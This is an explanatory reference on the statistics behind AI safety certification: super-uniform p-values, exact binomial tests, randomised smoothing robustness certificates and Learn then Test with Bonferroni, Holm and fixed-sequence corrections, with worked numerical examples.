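# Super-uniform p-values and how significance thresholds decide safety claims

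## What a super-uniform p-value is and how a threshold turns it into a decision

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that an analyst computes from data to test a hypothesis, called the null hypothesis. It tends to be small when the data would be surprising if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a threshold fixed in advance, very often 0.05. A p-value is super-uniform, or valid, if a true null hypothesis produces small values no more often than a uniform random draw between 0 and 1 would. This means the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time, and likewise for every other number in the interval.

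If the null hypothesis is "this model is unsafe", a tester who declares the model safe only when a super-uniform p-value is at most 0.05 will pass an unsafe model at most 5% of the time. Machine-learning researchers have adopted tests of this kind because nobody can try a large model on every input it might receive, so a claim about its behaviour has to rest on a sample. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) builds a general method for choosing a model's settings with such tests, and gives "an AI model is not reliable" and "a new drug is not effective" as typical null hypotheses. Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out most of the theory by 1933, and Fisher and Neyman then spent decades arguing over what it meant.

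### Risk, and the two numbers in a safety claim

Take a language model that answers customers' questions, and suppose that each answer either passes or fails some check, such as whether it reveals another customer's address. The model's risk is the probability that it fails on a question drawn at random from the questions customers actually send. (More generally, risk is the expected value of a loss, a score between 0 and 1 for how bad an answer is. Scoring a failure as 1 and a pass as 0 gives the probability of failure.)

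Nobody knows the model's true risk, but a tester can have a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the developer kept out of training and that are used only to compute the p-value. Suppose the calibration set holds 59 prompts and the model fails on none of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true risk may not be. A model with a risk of 1% would have no failures on 59 prompts 55% of the time, and a model with a risk of 3% would have none about one time in six.

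A safety claim therefore needs two numbers. The risk limit, α, is the largest risk that counts as safe, where risk is how often the model fails its users. The significance level, ζ, is the chance the tester will tolerate of declaring a model safe when its risk is above α, which can happen through an unlucky draw of prompts. People often set both at 5% and then confuse them. A model that meets α = 0.05 may fail one customer in twenty, whatever the value of ζ.

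Lowering α also takes many more extra prompts than lowering ζ. With α = ζ = 0.05, a tester needs 59 prompts without a failure, as the arithmetic below shows. Cutting ζ to 0.01 for more confidence raises the requirement to 90, while cutting α to 0.01 for a stricter limit raises it to 299.

### The definition, and a proof in one line

Here the null hypothesis is that the model's risk is above α. To certify the model is to reject that hypothesis and so accept the safety claim. A p-value p is super-uniform if, for every model whose risk is above α and for every number u between 0 and 1,

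P(p ≤ u) ≤ u.

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set, with the model and its risk held fixed. The inequality has to hold for every unsafe model, whether its risk is 5.1% or 60%.

Super-uniformity can be shown on a graph with u on the horizontal axis and the probability that the p-value is u or less on the vertical axis. For a uniform random number, this curve (its cumulative distribution function) is the diagonal of the unit square. For a super-uniform p-value and an unsafe model, the curve lies on or below the diagonal everywhere. "Super" refers to the values of p, which tend to be larger than uniform draws, and not to the height of the curve. A lower curve on the left of the graph means that small p-values are rarer.

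Now let the tester certify the model whenever p ≤ ζ. For an unsafe model,

P(certify) = P(p ≤ ζ) ≤ ζ,

where the last step is the definition with u = ζ. That is the whole proof, and Farzaneh and Simeone need no more than this either.

That line uses the inequality only at u = ζ, so a violation at u = 0.9 would not affect a test at 0.05. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) describes a running statistic for monitoring a process over time that satisfies the inequality for every u up to 1/2, but not for all u. Full super-uniformity lets the tester choose any ζ, or divide ζ among several tests, without checking the inequality again each time.

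The tester is free to choose the threshold ζ only before seeing the data. The p-value is often described as the smallest significance level at which the test would have rejected. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that this description is counterfactual, because the tester did not fix that level beforehand, and that setting ζ equal to p afterwards carries no guarantee. If ζ is set that way, p is always at most ζ, so every model passes.

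### The exact binomial p-value

When each prompt yields a pass or a failure, the natural p-value is the probability of seeing no more failures than the tester observed if the true failure rate were exactly α. It is called the exact binomial p-value because the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials follows a binomial distribution.

In the running example, the tester has 59 prompts, no failures and α = 0.05. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time passes any one prompt with probability 0.95 and passes all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, which is the p-value. Because it is below 0.05, the tester certifies the model. With 58 prompts and no failures, the p-value would have been 0.051, and the tester would not have certified the model.

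Suppose instead that the model fails once. The p-value now also includes the probability of exactly one failure, which is 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.1506. This brings the p-value to 0.199, so the tester does not certify the model.

The proof that this p-value is super-uniform has two steps, and *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives it for a question-answering system. Let F(k, r) be the probability that a model with risk r fails on k or fewer of the n prompts. If the tester observes K failures, the p-value is F(K, α). Let R be the model's true risk, and assume R is at or above α.

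Raising the risk never makes low failure counts more likely, so F(k, R) ≤ F(k, α) for every k. We can see this by giving each prompt a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a failure whenever that number is below the risk. Increasing the risk from α to R keeps every existing failure and may add new ones. The p-value F(K, α) is therefore at least F(K, R).

It remains to show that F(K, R) is itself seldom small. Fix u, and let c be the largest count for which F(c, R) ≤ u. (If there is no such count, F(K, R) cannot be u or less, and the probability in question is zero.) Then F(K, R) ≤ u happens exactly when K ≤ c. The probability that K ≤ c is F(c, R), by the definition of F, and c was chosen to keep that at or below u. Putting the pieces together,

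P(p ≤ u) ≤ P(F(K, R) ≤ u) = F(c, R) ≤ u.

The system that Jia and colleagues study can answer a question from the language model alone, answer it from documents it looks up, or decline to answer. Only wrong answers count as failures. Because the system can decline, the number of answered questions is random. Jia and colleagues hold that number fixed, apply the argument above, and then average over the values it could have taken. The bound is u for each value, so it is also u on average.

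The proof uses no approximation and requires no minimum sample size, whereas a test that replaces the binomial sum with a bell curve satisfies the inequality only roughly. The proof does assume that the prompts are independent draws from the source that defines the risk. If 59 prompts are all rewordings of one question, they are not independent, and finding no failures among them supports a much weaker claim than the same result on 59 independent prompts.

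### Why the p-value is not exactly uniform

If the curve followed the diagonal, a tester who set ζ = 0.05 would certify a borderline unsafe model exactly 5% of the time. With the binomial p-value, the rate is lower for two reasons.

Failures come in whole numbers, so with 59 prompts the p-value can only be 0.0485 (no failures), 0.199 (one), 0.429 (two), 0.659 (three) and so on. For a model right at the limit, the curve is a staircase that touches the diagonal at each of these values and stays flat until the next. Any ζ from 0.0485 up to just under 0.199 therefore gives the same rule, which is to certify if and only if there are no failures. The false certification rate, the chance of certifying a model whose risk is above the limit, is at most 4.85% whether ζ is 0.05 or 0.10. A regulator who relaxed ζ from 0.05 to 0.10 would change nothing, while one who tightened it to 0.04 would make the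 59-prompt test impossible to pass.

Statisticians have an old remedy for this, which is to randomize the p-value. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) gives a general construction that turns a super-uniform p-value into an exactly uniform one that is never larger than the original. In the running example, a model with one failure would receive a random p-value between 0.0485 and 0.199 instead of a fixed 0.199. At ζ = 0.10, it would be certified about 34% of the time. The test would then use its full 10% allowance, but two developers with identical test records could receive different verdicts, which a safety regulator would probably struggle to defend.

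The other reason is that an unsafe model's failure rate may be far above the limit. The p-value is calculated using a failure rate of exactly α, the lowest that counts as unsafe. If the true rate is 8%, the probability of 59 clean prompts is 0.92⁵⁹, or about 0.7%. At 10%, it is 0.2%. The 5% guarantee is an upper bound, and only models just above the limit come close to it.

This second effect also occurs when the data aren't whole numbers. *A Change-Point Approach to Estimating the Proportion of False Null Hypotheses* (2023) studies it with measurements that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, where the null hypothesis is that the mean is zero or less. The p-value is calculated as if the mean were exactly zero, the null value closest to the alternative, which statisticians call the least favourable one. The p-value is 0.05 or below about 3.3% of the time if the true mean is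 −0.2, and about once in 7,500 tests if it is −2.

A cruder formula can make the gap much wider. Farzaneh and Simeone use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, to prove that exp(−2n(α − r)²) is a super-uniform p-value for any loss between 0 and 1. Here n is the sample size and r is the observed average loss (if r is above α, the p-value is 1). For 59 clean prompts at α = 0.05, the formula gives 0.745, and it would take 600 clean prompts to get below 0.05. The formula is valid and handles graded scores, which the binomial calculation cannot, but for plain passes and failures it needs about ten times as many clean prompts in this example.

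### Two kinds of error

A p-value can therefore be valid without helping to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. For example, a random number generated without any data about the model is a valid p-value if its distribution is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.05, it would certify 5% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A p-value that always equals 1 is also valid, but it would never certify a model.

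A useful test differs from these in its power, the probability that it certifies a safe model. Failing to certify a model whose risk is below the limit is a missed certification. Statisticians call a false certification a type I error and a missed certification a type II error. The significance level caps the probability of a false certification but not that of a missed one.

In the 59-prompt test the missed certifications are numerous. A model with a true risk of 1%, five times better than the limit requires, fails at least once in 59 prompts about 45% of the time, and the tester then refuses it. A model with a risk of 0.1% still meets that fate about 6% of the time. The remedy is a larger sample that leaves room for a failure or two:

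| Failures allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of certifying a model just above the 5% limit | Chance of refusing a model with a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.85% | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 5.00% | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 4.95% | 13% |

All three rows give nearly the same protection against an unsafe model, and the extra prompts mostly benefit the developer of a good one. But the tester has to pick a row before testing, because planning for 59 prompts and then extending the run to 93 after seeing one failure raises the false certification rate to about 7.5%.

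### Putting "unsafe" in the null hypothesis

Most scientific tests use the opposite kind of null hypothesis, that there is no difference, no effect or no harm. The term goes back to Fisher's account of his colleague Muriel Bristol, who claimed she could tell how a cup of tea had been made. According to *Milk, Tea, and Statistics*, Fisher set out to reject the hypothesis that her choices were random, rather than to prove that she could tell the cups apart. This suits research because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a discovery.

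A safety test works badly when its null hypothesis is that the model is safe. Suppose a tester takes the same limit of 5%, makes "the risk is at most 5%" the null hypothesis, and looks for evidence of harm at the 0.05 level. With 59 prompts, a significant result requires at least seven failures, and a model with a true risk of 8% produces six or fewer about 81% of the time. The test misses the same model about 93% of the time with 20 prompts, about 96% of the time with 10, and always with none. Less testing therefore makes it more likely that the tester can truthfully report no statistically significant evidence of harm, even though the model's risk is above the limit.

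With "unsafe" as the null hypothesis, the 8% model obtains a certificate from the 59-prompt test 0.7% of the time. No model can obtain one from 20 prompts, because even a run with no failures gives p = 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. Too little data now leads to a refusal, so the burden of proof falls on the party that wants to make the safety claim, which is usually also the one able to run more prompts.

Fisher warned against reading a non-significant result as proof. He wrote in 1935 that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved", a line that Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes with some dismay. His example was the claim that a taster is never wrong, which a single wrong cup disproves but no finite number of right cups can prove. Similarly, if α is zero in the binomial formula, a clean run of n prompts has a p-value of 1ⁿ,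 which is 1 however large n is. A test of this kind can support the claim that a model fails rarely, at some stated rate, but not that it never fails.

The warning also applies to the reversed test. One failure in 59 prompts gives p = 0.199 and no certificate, but the observed failure rate is 1.7%, well under the limit. The tester has not shown that the model is safe, but it would be a mistake to announce that it is unsafe.

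### Fisher's evidence and Neyman and Pearson's rule

A p-value of 0.0485 is not the probability that the particular model being tested is unsafe. The founders of hypothesis testing disagreed about what it does mean for that model, and their disagreement affects what we can honestly claim in a certificate.

Fisher saw a test as a way of learning from data. He recommended 5% as a convenient threshold and published tables that made it easy to use, but he objected to treating it as a standing rule. *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (Lehmann, 1993) quotes him as saying that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" to apply from year to year in all circumstances. He thought a researcher weighs each case in light of the evidence and his own ideas. By 1955 Fisher was complaining that others had recast his tests as "some kind of acceptance procedure", like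 those factories use on batches of goods (summary reprinted in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher*, 2018).

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They proposed instead a "rule of behaviour" in which one computes a number from the data and rejects the hypothesis if the number passes a fixed point. Following such a rule ensures that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", but they were explicit that it does not establish whether the hypothesis is true in any individual case.

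The inequality P(p ≤ ζ) ≤ ζ is a Neyman-Pearson guarantee. It describes how often the procedure passes an unsafe model over repeated draws of the prompts, and does not rate the particular model being tested. If one developer has 59 clean prompts and another has 299, both with α = ζ = 0.05, the p-values are 0.0485 and about two in ten million, but the two models get the same certificate. Fisher would have found that absurd, and most people reading the two test records would agree. Farzaneh and Simeone allow p to be read informally as a measure of evidence, but caution that its usefulness depends on the test's power against the alternative of interest. A sensible report would give both the certificate and the p-value, as long as nobody adjusts ζ after seeing the p-value.

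Nothing in Neyman and Pearson's theory makes ζ = 0.05 the right threshold for certifying a model whose failures could kill someone. The fixed 5% level, which many people associate with them, came to them from Fisher's tables; Lehmann cites a 1978 letter in which Pearson told Neyman how much harder their work would have been without those tables. In their own paper, they recommended no standard level. They compared the problem to a court that may convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one, and observed that which error is worse depends on the punishment and on the danger to the community. Mathematics can show how to control the two errors, they wrote, but the balance "must be left to the investigator".

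The sharpest disagreement was over errors of the second kind. Fisher held that nobody can calculate their frequency from the null hypothesis alone, because it depends on how closely the rival hypotheses resemble the null. Neyman (1956) replied that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without stated alternatives and the probabilities of both kinds of error. The 59-prompt test partly supports both positions. Its rate of missed certification is 70% for a model with a 2% risk, 45% at 1% and 6% at 0.1%, so a tester who doesn't know the model's risk doesn't know which rate applies. But without such rates, the tester could not distinguish this test from one that refuses every model, which also has a false certification rate below 5%. Lehmann concludes that the two theories complement each other in their main practical aspects, and that seems right for certification. A developer planning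 a test can calculate the refusal rate for the risk the model is believed to have, and include enough prompts to make that rate acceptable before running the test.

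## Randomised smoothing: testing one input under random noise

Altering a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers call such an alteration an adversarial perturbation. Stronger attacks later broke most of the proposed defences, so some groups turned to defences that come with a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave one that works for a classifier of any size. Its statistical part is the exact binomial test from the previous section, applied to noisy copies of a single image instead of prompts from many customers.

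### From noisy copies to a certified radius

The tester starts with a photograph and a trained network, the base classifier. To make a noisy copy, the tester adds an independent random number to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels the copy, and that label counts as one vote. The smoothed classifier returns the class that would get the largest share of votes over an unlimited number of noisy copies. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may remain easy to fool.

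Cohen and colleagues certify a photograph in four steps:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the candidate's votes.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy votes for the candidate. The bound comes out too high with probability at most ζ = 0.001.
4. Abstain if the bound is one half or less. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

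Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, or 0.57 when σ is 0.25. No perturbation shorter than 0.57 can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel by the full 255 steps of the usual colour scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

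The votes in step 2 have to be fresh because reusing the first batch would bias the test towards a class that led it by luck. If the class chosen from the first batch is wrong, its true vote probability is at most one half, and the procedure abstains with probability at least 0.999. A candidate needs about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes to avoid abstention.

### Why a share of votes gives a radius

Suppose the base classifier picks the candidate for a noisy copy with probability at least q, and an attacker then shifts the photograph by a perturbation of length d. The noise has the same distribution but is now centred on the shifted photograph, so the candidate's share of the votes may fall. How far it can fall depends on the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about that classifier, so they look for the worst one possible.

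An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the 1933 result on most powerful tests, shows that the worst base classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of votes for the candidate falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(q). Since the real base classifier might be this one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone.

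A small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists just beyond it, because the radius has to hold even for the worst base classifier, and most are not that bad. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input, yet their theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero at one point.

### The confidence bound as a binomial test

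This procedure gives a p-value for any radius r fixed in advance. A noisy copy fails if the classifier does not assign it to the candidate class. The theorem certifies r if the risk over noisy copies is below α = 1 − Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, α is 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3%, so the null hypothesis is that at least 2.3% of noisy copies fail. The exact binomial p-value for this hypothesis is super-uniform, by the proof in the previous section.

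The lower bound in step 3, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, comes from applying the same test to a range of vote probabilities. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) defines it as the edge of the set of vote probabilities that a binomial test would not reject. If we test "the candidate's vote probability is at most q" at level ζ, increasing q from zero, the test rejects low values of q, and the bound is the point where it stops rejecting. The bound is therefore at least Φ(r/σ) exactly when the p-value for radius r is at most ζ.

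The tester chooses α after seeing the votes, because they report the largest radius that passes. This doesn't invalidate the guarantee, though choosing ζ after seeing the votes would. A reported radius can be false only if the bound exceeds the true vote probability, which happens only if the test rejects the true value. This event is the same for every radius, so the probability of reporting a false radius is at most ζ.

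The binomial test also needs independent trials with a constant failure rate. That assumption was doubtful for customers' prompts, but it holds here because the tester draws each noise sample independently from the same distribution.

### A ceiling that more robustness cannot raise

If all 100,000 noisy copies vote for the candidate, the bound is 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the maximum even for a classifier that gives every image the same label, although no perturbation can change its prediction. Only more samples can raise the maximum, and the number needed grows quickly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

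The ceiling is visible in the results. At σ = 0.5 it lies at 1.9, and Cohen and colleagues certify 29% of their ImageNet photographs at radius 1.5 but none at 2.0. (Their main table credits σ = 0.5 with 19% at radius 2.0, which is impossible; their appendix correctly gives σ = 1.0.)

Voráček points out that the bound is needlessly cautious when the true vote probability is close to 1. If that probability is above 0.99993, the bound cannot exceed it whatever the vote count, so the false certification rate is zero instead of the permitted 0.1%. This is the same staircase effect as in the 59-prompt test, and Voráček's remedy is again to randomize, which makes the certified radii somewhat larger.

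### Results from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that receive both the correct label and a certificate for that radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, after training the base classifier on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 photographs and 10,000 noisy copies of each, also at ζ = 0.001.

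| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The test has hardly changed between the two columns. The improvement comes from the base classifier, which now uses a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from pictures, before assigning a label. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so this addition needs no new proof. The six-point lead of Hedayatnia and colleagues over an earlier diffusion method at radius 0.5 is only six images out of 100, but the gain since 2019 is much too large to be chance.

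Choosing σ remains a compromise, because heavier noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but obscures the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so it must be certified too. Sun and colleagues run two tests at ζ/2 each and report the smaller radius, which limits the total chance of error to 0.001. On ImageNet they certify 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. Both results fall between those of two fixed settings, since a σ of 0.5 certifies 64.4% and 0% at those radii, and a σ of 1.0 certifies 47.8% and 24.0%.

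The usual complaint about randomised smoothing is that it is slow. In 2019 one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 images in the standard test collection at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours. Some of this computation is unnecessary, since ten votes may already show that an image has no chance of being certified. Voráček therefore uses tests that let the tester stop early without losing the guarantee.

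Other shortcuts replace the network with something that takes less computation, and then the p-value may no longer apply to the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distribution of the network's outputs with a formula, draws samples from the formula, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to those samples. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But the binomial step controls only the error from sampling the formula. The paper uses a theoretical argument to address whether the formula describes the network, and no value of ζ accounts for errors in that approximation.

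For language models, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) replaces Gaussian noise with deletion. The method repeatedly keeps a random selection of a prompt's words or word fragments and classifies what is left as safe or harmful. The certificate gives the number of words or fragments an attacker could edit without changing the verdict, and the procedure can again abstain. The certificate covers only a filter's verdict on one prompt, not what a chatbot writes. For models that handle both images and text, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certification suits single perception components, such as the one that reads the image, and that certifying the whole system through to its written answer remains difficult.

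### One image, and no population of images

The probability in a smoothing certificate is over the noise that the tester adds, with the photograph held fixed. The test uses no calibration set and does not depend on the distribution of photographs. The certificate therefore remains valid even for a photograph unlike anything in the training data, but it gives no information about the next photograph. A claim about risk averaged over a population under attack needs a different test, such as PROSAC, which this reference covers later.

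Park and colleagues use a shortcut. They train a second network to predict the vote share from one pass over the clean image, and they use a calibration set of images to work out how much to subtract from its predictions. The resulting bound holds with the stated probability only on average over images from the same source as the calibration set. A user who sends unusual photographs loses this guarantee, which the original procedure would still provide.

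A smoothing certificate does not guarantee that the label is right, either. The procedure does not use the correct label, so it can certify a wrong answer as stable. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the smoothed classifier labelled about 69% of the ImageNet photographs correctly and about 30% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 1%. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but calculating it requires an answer key, which a user with a new photograph does not have.

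The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's exact answer, which nobody can compute, so a working system has to estimate it by voting over noisy copies of each image it receives. Cohen and colleagues do this with as few as 100 copies, in 0.15 seconds, and use a binomial test to check that the leading class is ahead of the runner-up. If the lead is not statistically significant, the system abstains, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 4% with 1,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the exact answer but can push the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains most of the time, which may be nearly as bad as a wrong label for a car's camera.

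### Counting errors over many images and pixels

Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false. Over 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, and the chance of at least one is at most 39%. Both figures assume the worst case, in which any certificate issued would be false.

This hardly matters for an average over many images. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns their count of certificates into a lower bound on the number of true ones. At 99.9% confidence, it reduces the 49% at radius 0.5 to about 48%. That figure describes only the 500 photographs they tested. Extending it to all of ImageNet adds an uncertainty of about four points either way, because of the choice of photographs, and the wider estimate does depend on the data distribution.

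The errors do matter when one decision depends on many certificates. In image segmentation, a network assigns every pixel a class, such as road or pavement. A Cityscapes street scene has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, about 2.1 million. At ζ = 0.001 per pixel, one image could contain about 2,100 false certificates.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with one p-value per pixel. They fix a threshold τ, such as 0.75, and for each pixel test the null hypothesis that its candidate class wins at most that share of the votes. A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of any false certificate in the picture below 0.001. Pixels whose null hypothesis is not rejected get no label. The rest share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Every pixel can use the same noisy copies of the picture, because the correction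 does not require the tests to be independent.

The correction raises the number of votes needed only modestly. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone needs 89 votes, and simply dividing ζ by 2.1 million raises this to 98. A stable pixel usually still passes, because its p-value is tiny when its vote share is well above τ. Fischer and colleagues give this as their reason for testing against a fixed threshold instead of computing the largest possible radius for each pixel.

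Letting individual pixels abstain is just as important, because one unstable pixel on the edge of a pavement would void a certificate that had to cover the whole image. On 100 Cityscapes images at half resolution, the certified labels were correct for 88% of pixels and the method abstained on 6%, while an undefended network got 96% right with no guarantee. Processing the noisy copies raised the time per image from 0.4 seconds to 76. The number of copies also limits what can be certified, as it does for single images. With 300 copies, the certified share dropped suddenly once τ rose much above 0.92, because even a unanimous vote no longer gave a small enough p-value.

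### Verification without a p-value

Some methods certify a network by analysing its weights instead of sampling, so they have no ζ. An exact verifier searches for a perturbation within the radius that changes the label, and either finds one or proves that none exists. A conservative verifier issues a certificate if it can prove that none exists, and otherwise issues no certificate. If the proof and the code are correct, a certificate from either kind of verifier is never false.

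One conservative method uses the Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the network's outputs by at most K × d. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews the theory. Let m be the gap between the top two class scores. Moving the input by d can shrink the gap between any two scores by at most √2 × K × d, so the label cannot change while d is less than m/(√2K). With m = 1 and K = 1, the certified radius is 0.71, and computing it takes one run of the network instead of 100,000.

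A useful K is hard to obtain. Cohen and colleagues observe that the known bounds on K tend to be very loose for expressive networks, which makes the radius tiny. When they wrote, exact verifiers had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Progress since then has been steady. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on eight teams that ran their tools on 25 sets of problems. But Sun and colleagues still judged in 2025 that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models.

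That judgement now needs a qualification. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-based certification to networks with a billion parameters and improves on prior work on ImageNet by 8% at radius 1, a distance that researchers mostly used for smoothing. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the same idea to labelling pixels. Both depend on networks designed to have a small, known K, so a developer with an existing network usually has to build and train a new one. Smoothing needs only the ability to run the network, but it often works badly unless the developer adds a denoiser or retrains the network on noisy images.

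## Learn then Test: choosing a safe setting from many candidates

A smoothing certificate concerns one classifier and one photograph. A more common situation is that a developer has a finished model with a setting still to choose, such as how confident the model must be before it answers, and hundreds of possible values for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Learn then Test*, turned this choice into a set of hypothesis tests. (They posted the first version in 2021.) The method has four steps:

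1. Train the model, freeze it, and list the candidate settings before looking at the calibration set.
2. Give each candidate the null hypothesis "its risk exceeds α", and compute a super-uniform p-value for it from the calibration set.
3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, and certify the settings whose null hypotheses it rejects.
4. Use any certified setting. If there are none, make no safety claim.

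The method treats the model as a black box and does not retrain it. Steps 1 and 2 repeat the test from the first section for each candidate, but step 3 introduces a new problem.

### Why one valid p-value per setting is not enough

Suppose a developer has 20 settings, all with a risk just above α, and tests each on its own fresh calibration set at the 5% level. Each setting has up to a 5% chance of passing. If that chance is the full 5%, the probability that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the probability of at least one false certification is 64%. If the developer deploys a setting that passed, it will be unsafe. Each of the 20 p-values is super-uniform, but the smallest is not, because it is 0.05 or less 64% of the time.

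In practice the developer tests all the settings on the same calibration set, which makes the p-values dependent. Twenty identical settings would pass or fail together, so the chance of a false certification would stay at 5%. In the worst case, each setting would pass on a different twentieth of the possible calibration sets, and the chance would be 100%. The developer seldom knows where the real candidates fall between these extremes, so the correction has to work for any kind of dependence.

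Ordinary tuning by grid search tries every setting and keeps the one with the lowest observed risk, without testing whether its true risk is below the limit. That setting may have scored lowest by luck. Farzaneh and Simeone compared grid search with a valid selection rule on a small classifier, using many random splits of the data, a risk limit of α = 0.2 and an allowed error rate of ζ = 0.1. The valid rule chose settings above the risk limit in no more than 10% of splits, while grid search did so in more than 10%.

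The quantity to control is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false certification among all the candidates.

### Three corrections on one table

In this example, the customer-service model from the first section has a filter that estimates the chance that an answer reveals personal data and withholds the answer if the estimate is above a cut-off. A low cut-off is cautious but withholds many harmless answers. A failure is a prompt on which the system sends out another customer's address. The table shows invented results for five cut-offs, all tested on the same 300 prompts with α = ζ = 0.05. The p-values are from exact binomial tests, and the number in brackets is the threshold that the correction applies to that row.

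| Cut-off | Answers sent | Failures | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 4 | 0.0007 | pass (0.01) | pass (0.01) | pass (0.05) |
| 2% | 70% | 6 | 0.0066 | pass (0.01) | pass (0.0125) | pass (0.05) |
| 5% | 78% | 7 | 0.0160 | fail (0.01) | pass (0.0167) | pass (0.05) |
| 10% | 84% | 8 | 0.0341 | fail (0.01) | fail (0.025) | pass (0.05) |
| 20% | 90% | 11 | 0.178 | fail (0.01) | not reached | fail (0.05) |

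**Bonferroni** divides ζ by the number of candidates and compares every p-value with the result, here 0.05/5 = 0.01. It certifies two cut-offs. Each unsafe setting passes with probability at most 0.01 because its p-value is super-uniform. The probability that at least one unsafe setting passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most 0.05 because there are at most five unsafe settings.

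**Holm's procedure** first compares the smallest p-value with ζ/5. If it passes, the next smallest is compared with the looser threshold ζ/4, the one after that with ζ/3, and so on until one fails. In the table, the third-smallest p-value, 0.0160, is below 0.05/3 and passes, but the fourth, 0.0341, is above 0.05/2, so Holm certifies three cut-offs.

Even with its looser thresholds, Holm keeps the probability of certifying any unsafe setting to at most ζ. Suppose m of the five settings are unsafe, and consider the first unsafe one that Holm certifies. Only safe settings, of which there are 5 − m, can have been certified before it, so at least m settings remain and the threshold is at most ζ/m. A false certification therefore requires at least one of the m unsafe settings to have a p-value of ζ/m or less, which has probability at most m × ζ/m = ζ. Holm certifies everything that Bonferroni does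 and sometimes more, under the same assumptions, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler to explain.

In **fixed-sequence testing**, the developer must order the candidates before seeing the calibration data, then test them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Testing the cut-offs from most to least cautious certifies four. The proof depends only on the first unsafe setting in the order, because the developer can't certify any other unsafe setting without certifying that one first, and it passes with probability at most ζ.

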